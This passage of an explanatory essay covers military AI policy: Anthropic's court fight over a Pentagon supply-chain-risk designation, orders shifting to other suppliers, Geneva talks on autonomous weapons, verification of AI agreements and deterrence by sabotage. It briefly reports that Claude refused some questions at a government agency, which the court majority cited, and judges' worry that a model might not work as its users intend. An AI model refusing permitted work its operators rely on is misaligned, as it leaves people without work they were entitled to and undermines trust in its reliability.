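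The appeals court in Washington heard the case on the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation under that law while the lawsuit continued, reasoning that the company's likely losses were limited and that judges shouldn't manage how the military got AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth's concern was reasonable because Claude had refused to answer some questions at one agency and because Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also said the law didn't require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed on that point and would have ruled for Anthropic.

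Judge Lin and the appeals court considered much the same facts, but Lin saw the government's action as retaliation for public criticism, while the appeals court saw it as a response to failed contract talks. Both motives were probably present, since the government could have let the contract lapse if it had only wanted another supplier.

The second designation was still in force at the start of December 2026. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The administration isn't united. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite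 Lutnick comments*, reported that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in September after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made comments that seemed to contradict it.

### Where the orders went

When Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, the Pentagon's demand for AI models moved to other suppliers rather than increasing. Musk's company xAI had accepted terms allowing all lawful uses before the deadline, and OpenAI followed within hours. This is diversion, in which a buyer gets from one supplier what another won't sell it. Unlike in substitution, the buyer ends up with much the same product.

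According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its contracts also contain limits, barring the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions. That list is slightly longer than Anthropic's, which raises the question of why the Pentagon punished Anthropic and hired OpenAI.

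OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms probably differ mainly in who decides the limits on military use. The contract language that OpenAI published in February and March let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. If the Pentagon changed its policy, that limit might shrink. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed the use. OpenAI's limits still have some force, because it kept control of its own safety software and said that it could end the contract over a violation. But outsiders can't read the full contracts, and nobody has reported a case that tested them.

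The diversion was partial and slow. The government kept using its version of Claude and working with Anthropic after the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Pentagon had set 30 September, seven months after Hegseth's announcement, as the deadline for ending all dealings with the company. If changing suppliers takes that long, one company's refusal can delay a use it objects to, at least where its product is already built into the customer's systems.

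A refusal could still raise total demand in two ways. A government that no longer trusts a single supplier might pay for several and end up with more capacity than it needs, or it might build its own. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, far more than it pays any AI company. Anthropic's refusal would have greatly increased demand if it led officials to add that money, but the timing makes this doubtful. Budgets of this size take many months to prepare, and the request came out only weeks after the dispute became public. Internal drafts from 2025 would settle whether the dispute had much to do with the request, by showing how much of the $46 billion was already planned.

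### Should suppliers set limits?

People who object to limits like Anthropic's mostly worry about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks it shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box".

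This is a good argument against using a model in combat when nobody can predict its refusals, but it is weaker against contractual limits, because a written limit is about as predictable as a refusal can be. The Pentagon knew in 2025 that Anthropic would not sell Claude for use in autonomous weapons, and could have planned around that. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The judges relied instead on how the company trains the model, a concern that would apply equally to any other supplier's model.

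Ben Thompson's objection to private power also applies to surveillance, since voters can remove a president who misuses it but not the head of a company. But Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from buying from other companies.

Defenders of the limits say that the law hasn't kept up with the technology. American agencies can already buy people's location records and browsing histories from data brokers, often without a warrant. That was tolerable when no agency had the staff to read them all, but an AI model could use lawfully bought records to assemble a profile of every citizen. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore permits uses that legislators haven't yet thought to forbid. Anthropic also argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose targets alone, and a manufacturer probably knows more about its product's reliability than its customer does. Foretek (2026) reported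 in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to rehear the case.

The practical objection to a supplier limiting how its AI is used is that the limit achieves little if a competitor accepts the work. Suppose each capable supplier has an even chance of refusing some use and decides independently. With one supplier, the government is refused half the time. With two, both refuse a quarter of the time, and with four, all refuse about 6 per cent of the time.

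Suppliers can influence each other's decisions, though. If one company's refusal makes it easier for the others to refuse, because staff demand it or customers come to expect it, then four suppliers could behave almost like one. The designation discouraged refusal. Anthropic told the full court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply-chain risk too.

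It isn't obvious which effect has been stronger. OpenAI took the order that Anthropic lost, but four months later it published limits on similar uses and said it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A law would bind every American supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't get around it by switching companies. The Pentagon could still use open-weight models or train its own, and a Chinese supplier to the Chinese army wouldn't be bound by the law.

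## Proposed limits on military AI and whether they could be checked

Buyers would rush to get autonomous weapons before a ban only if they thought one might come. Diplomats have discussed limits in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols include a ban on blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. In November 2026 the members agreed to continue their work for another two years, without deciding whether the result will be binding.

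### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements" of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that the laws of war apply to it, and require enough human control and judgement to comply with those laws. They also list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

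The experts got this far partly by dropping stricter passages. Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted that the final text no longer called for the weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for their use to be traceable. Norway also regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Traceable use would have left records for inspectors to examine, so dropping that provision also made any later agreement harder to check.

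### What each side wanted

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He accepted that humans should control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

The American delegate praised the elements and asked for more time. The delegate wanted a mandate of several years, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. In November the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026).

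Israel stressed that the elements did not prejudge what kind of agreement might follow, and said it was ready to continue talks. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents of the push for binding rules.

China said it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a next step that everyone could accept. In November it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. China may give up little by taking this position. In a 2022 paper it called for a ban on weapons with five features, including that nobody can stop them once launched and that they can expand their own abilities as they learn, and few armies would want a weapon they couldn't call off.

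Counts of the states that wanted binding rules range from just over 95 to more than 100. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing, and Brazil wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked for a treaty to be negotiated within a year, before armies depend on the weapons. The ban on blinding lasers supports their point about timing, since it came before any army relied on such lasers.

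Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which all develop weapons that use AI, preferred a non-binding text, according to Antena 3. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but warned that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This is a serious objection, though the landmine treaty greatly reduced the production and trade of mines even though the United States, Russia and China did not join.

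### The November conference

Russia held up the review conference on its first day, 16 November, by objecting to the agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed talks on binding rules (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). By midweek a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was scaled back. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. Later versions replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions.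 Russia objected, and by half past three the prohibitions and restrictions had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. He blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise while the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks.

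### Did the talks lead anyone to buy?

The chance that a ban would bind the United States or Russia was always close to zero, because either could veto a protocol in Geneva and stay out of a treaty agreed elsewhere. In the earlier example, a government that will probably need the weapon would be justified in buying early only if that chance were at least 17 per cent. No binding rule was ever close to being adopted, so it's hard to blame the growth in autonomous weapons on the threat of one.

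The timing also suggests that the proposed limits did not create the demand for these weapons. Russia and Ukraine were already acquiring millions of drones in 2024, when the experts had just begun drafting. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for its drone programme about five months before the experts finished. Hegseth announced his Autonomous Warfare Command 26 days after the experts agreed on the elements, but he had been seeking the money for it since the spring.

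Countries that wanted a treaty would be more likely to rush to order weapons before it took effect, since their signatures would bind them. There is no obvious sign that Austria, Brazil or Mexico brought forward orders. But most of these countries buy few advanced weapons, so a small rush among them would be easy to miss.

The Geneva talks may have affected what governments ask for more than how much they buy. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2021 to reject lethal weapons that are completely outside human control. The makers of the attack drones Germany ordered in 2026 say a person approves each strike. German politicians might have insisted on human approval anyway, so this is only weak evidence that the talks had an effect.

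A better test of whether restrictions increase demand may come in 2028. If they do, and a binding protocol starts to look likely, the countries that intend to join it should order more autonomous weapons than similar countries that don't, and their orders should fall afterwards.

### Declarations and the US-China dialogue

Governments have also signed several non-binding statements. The United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree that their armed forces should train the people who use these systems, have senior officials review the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

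Support for another series of declarations has fallen. About 60 countries endorsed a text at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed that summit's text, and the United States and China both declined. Declarations like these are unlikely to make anyone rush to buy weapons, and they probably don't reduce demand much either, because they don't take any weapon off the market.

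Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting limits. Such measures can still reduce misunderstandings. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges in Geneva is one example.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither government can inspect the other's command system. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

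Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Antena 3 reported that, according to American officials, the need for human control over autonomous weapons came up in their talks that week. The exchange took place on time if a conversation between presidents counts. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

### What inspectors could check

The most detailed plans for checking an AI agreement concern the development of very advanced models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause development from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only at audited sites. An agreement on autonomous weapons would need different checks.

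| What to check | How | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales records, serial numbers, random counts | Smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small sites in ordinary buildings |
| Training of models | Records of each run, partly repeated by inspectors | Training on undeclared chips |
| Weapons | Counting them and examining their parts | Software installed later |
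| Human control | Sealed records of each attack | Unrecorded attacks, careless approvals |

Checking declared chips is fairly easy. If a country declared 100,000 chips at one site but had secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 300 of them at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Undeclared chips are a bigger problem, because random checks of declared chips can't find them. A secret site with 10,000 powerful chips would use about 14 megawatts of electricity, no more than many factories use.

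Monitoring training is harder, but it may be possible. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of the full training run to inspectors, who would repeat a few steps to check whether the results matched the snapshots. This could show how much computing power went into a model, but not whether an army planned to use it to choose targets.

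These checks would also miss most autonomous drones. The software that lets a small drone recognise a vehicle needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot, and it can run on a cheap chip inside the drone. A limit on large data centres would therefore not affect most of these weapons.

Weapons inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, they measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent, because methods for understanding the inner workings of a trained model are still too immature to settle a dispute between experts.

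Autonomy is the hardest thing to check, because software may be the only difference between a banned drone and a permitted one, and an army could change the software the day after an inspection. Showing inspectors the code wouldn't prove that the army will use the same code in a war, and would help an enemy learn how to fool the drone. Banning the cameras and processors that autonomy requires would also affect permitted drones, which use them to navigate and to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link.

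Another approach is to investigate attacks after they happen. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would immediately give an international body a short code calculated from the record. The code would reveal nothing by itself, but it would no longer match the record if the army later changed it. Investigators could ask to see the record of a suspicious attack without seeing the army's other records.

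This would make it harder to invent an approval after the event, but it wouldn't show that the operator had thought about the decision. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war, according to Antena 3. One operator could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours by spending 20 seconds on each, but would need about 167 hours at ten minutes each. The record could include how long each decision took, but an operator can leave a file open without reading it.

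### How an agreement can wear out

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that a pause in AI development gets harder to maintain over time, even if everyone complies. In his model, one country is six months ahead of another when both stop improving their AI. The gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more computing power it can use and the faster it catches up.

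At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its six-month lag, because it progresses mostly by learning what the leader has done, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. After two years of pause, it would need less than six months.

The next step in the model is to calculate how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time and 1.0 if it does. If p is the probability that the cheat is caught in time for the rival to respond, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which falls to the 2.5 from complying when p reaches about 32 per cent.

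If inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of detecting it within the w months available to respond is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32 per cent, m has to be 0.383/w, so halving the time available to respond doubles the monitoring required. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Since the payoff from complying is only 1.5 higher than the payoff from racing, neither country will accept an m above 0.0556. At that level, deterrence works only if there are at least 6.89 months to respond.

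| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of complying, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If responding to cheating took two months, the agreement would end at month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, complying would become more valuable and the agreement would last until month 25.5.

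Close rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement between them would work at the original monitoring cost, but they could start one at half that cost.

The exact numbers of months don't mean much, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration. He also points out that a 32 per cent chance of detection is only enough to remove the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and most governments would want better odds. The model leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

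The general argument is more convincing. The time to respond shrinks because computing power grows, so the agreement could also stop both countries from adding chips. Two years later, the follower would then still need 12 months to catch up. Such a limit might be practical to check, because chips are among the easier things to count. But the limit would be expensive, because the same chips also serve ordinary customers.

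By the same formula, limits on autonomous weapons would be much harder to enforce. If an army could convert its permitted drones into banned ones in three days with a software update, and the payoffs were the same as in Gan's example, deterring it would take about 120 times as much monitoring as deterring a country that needed a year.

An agreement that weakens over time could eventually increase demand for military AI, because a country with less time to respond has more reason to prepare in secret. But in Gan's model, both countries race from the beginning if there is no agreement, so it doesn't follow that they would have wanted less AI without one.

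### Deterrence by sabotage

Threats could replace some of this checking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under it, no country would try to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

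Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a form of AI deterrence already exists, because data centres are easy to damage and no major power would accept domination by another. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. This would not require a treaty or trust between rivals.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the timing differs. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. It must therefore notice the project in time, be willing to attack, and do enough damage.

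Suppose a country gains 10 if its project succeeds and loses 5 if a rival sabotages it. The project stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage reaches two thirds. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project in time, a 60 per cent chance of then daring to attack, and a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, the overall chance of sabotage is only 34 per cent, which is too low to deter the country. It would be just high enough if the country lost 20 instead of 5, so the threat works best against a country that would lose a lot from sabotage.

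Critics have disputed each of these steps. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that spies who watch data centres could miss an important advance in methods, and that false alarms could provoke attacks on harmless projects. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a determined country. The United States and China also seem unlikely to bomb each other's territory readily, since both have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that large AI projects employ too many people to keep secrets from foreign spies for long. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that spies could miss an advance, but it doesn't make an attack less dangerous.

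Sabotage can also make a country want the technology more. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building in Iraq. Iraq's effort to build a nuclear bomb had been hesitant until then. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began a much larger secret programme, which grew from a few hundred people to several thousand. It still hadn't produced a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it, so the attack may have delayed Iraq while increasing its demand for nuclear weapons.

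The Stuxnet computer worm, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them within about a year. A country that expected similar attacks on its AI projects would probably bury its data centres or split them into smaller sites, which would make its chips harder for inspectors to count. Deterrence by sabotage could therefore get in the way of a later agreement.

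### Race language in arguments about regulation

Opponents of AI regulation often say that their country is in a race and can't risk slowing down. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". That summer, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would help China, though the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. Many of the state laws covered subjects such as faked images and automated hiring, and it isn't obvious how they would affect the military balance between the United States and China.

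Warnings of an arms race can also be used to argue for limits. A 2015 open letter from AI researchers warned of such a race and called for a ban on autonomous weapons. People who agree that there is a race can still disagree about whether to limit it, depending on whether they think the other side would accept a limit and keep to it.

Critics say the argument assumes, without showing it, that the rival is racing and would keep racing whatever anyone else did. The rival may be hurrying because it sees others hurry. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could help to start one. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

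The argument that a rival would race regardless may assume its conclusion, but its critics haven't shown that the rival would hold back. After the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. Yet both countries stopped nuclear testing for almost three years from late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. Whether a rival would race has to be judged separately for each weapon.

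Gan's model gives the race argument some support when the rival races whatever the leader does. If both countries go at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. A rule that makes the leader slow down whenever the monthly risk gets too high raises this to 97 per cent, because the less careful follower catches up just when AI is most dangerous. But if the leader devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to improving its AI and 25 per cent to safety, the chance falls to 41 per cent and the leader stays ahead. These figures rest on rough guesses about the risks, but they show that some rules could be worth having even in a race.

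At the September meeting in Geneva, Russia relied on existing law, and the United States asked for more time to work out how that law applies. Neither delegation used the race argument. India came closer when it said that countries face different security realities and that rules shouldn't hold back legitimate research. Diplomats may avoid talk of winning because it would make other countries less willing to trust them. If so, officials' statements at home are probably better evidence of why they resist limits than their statements in Geneva.
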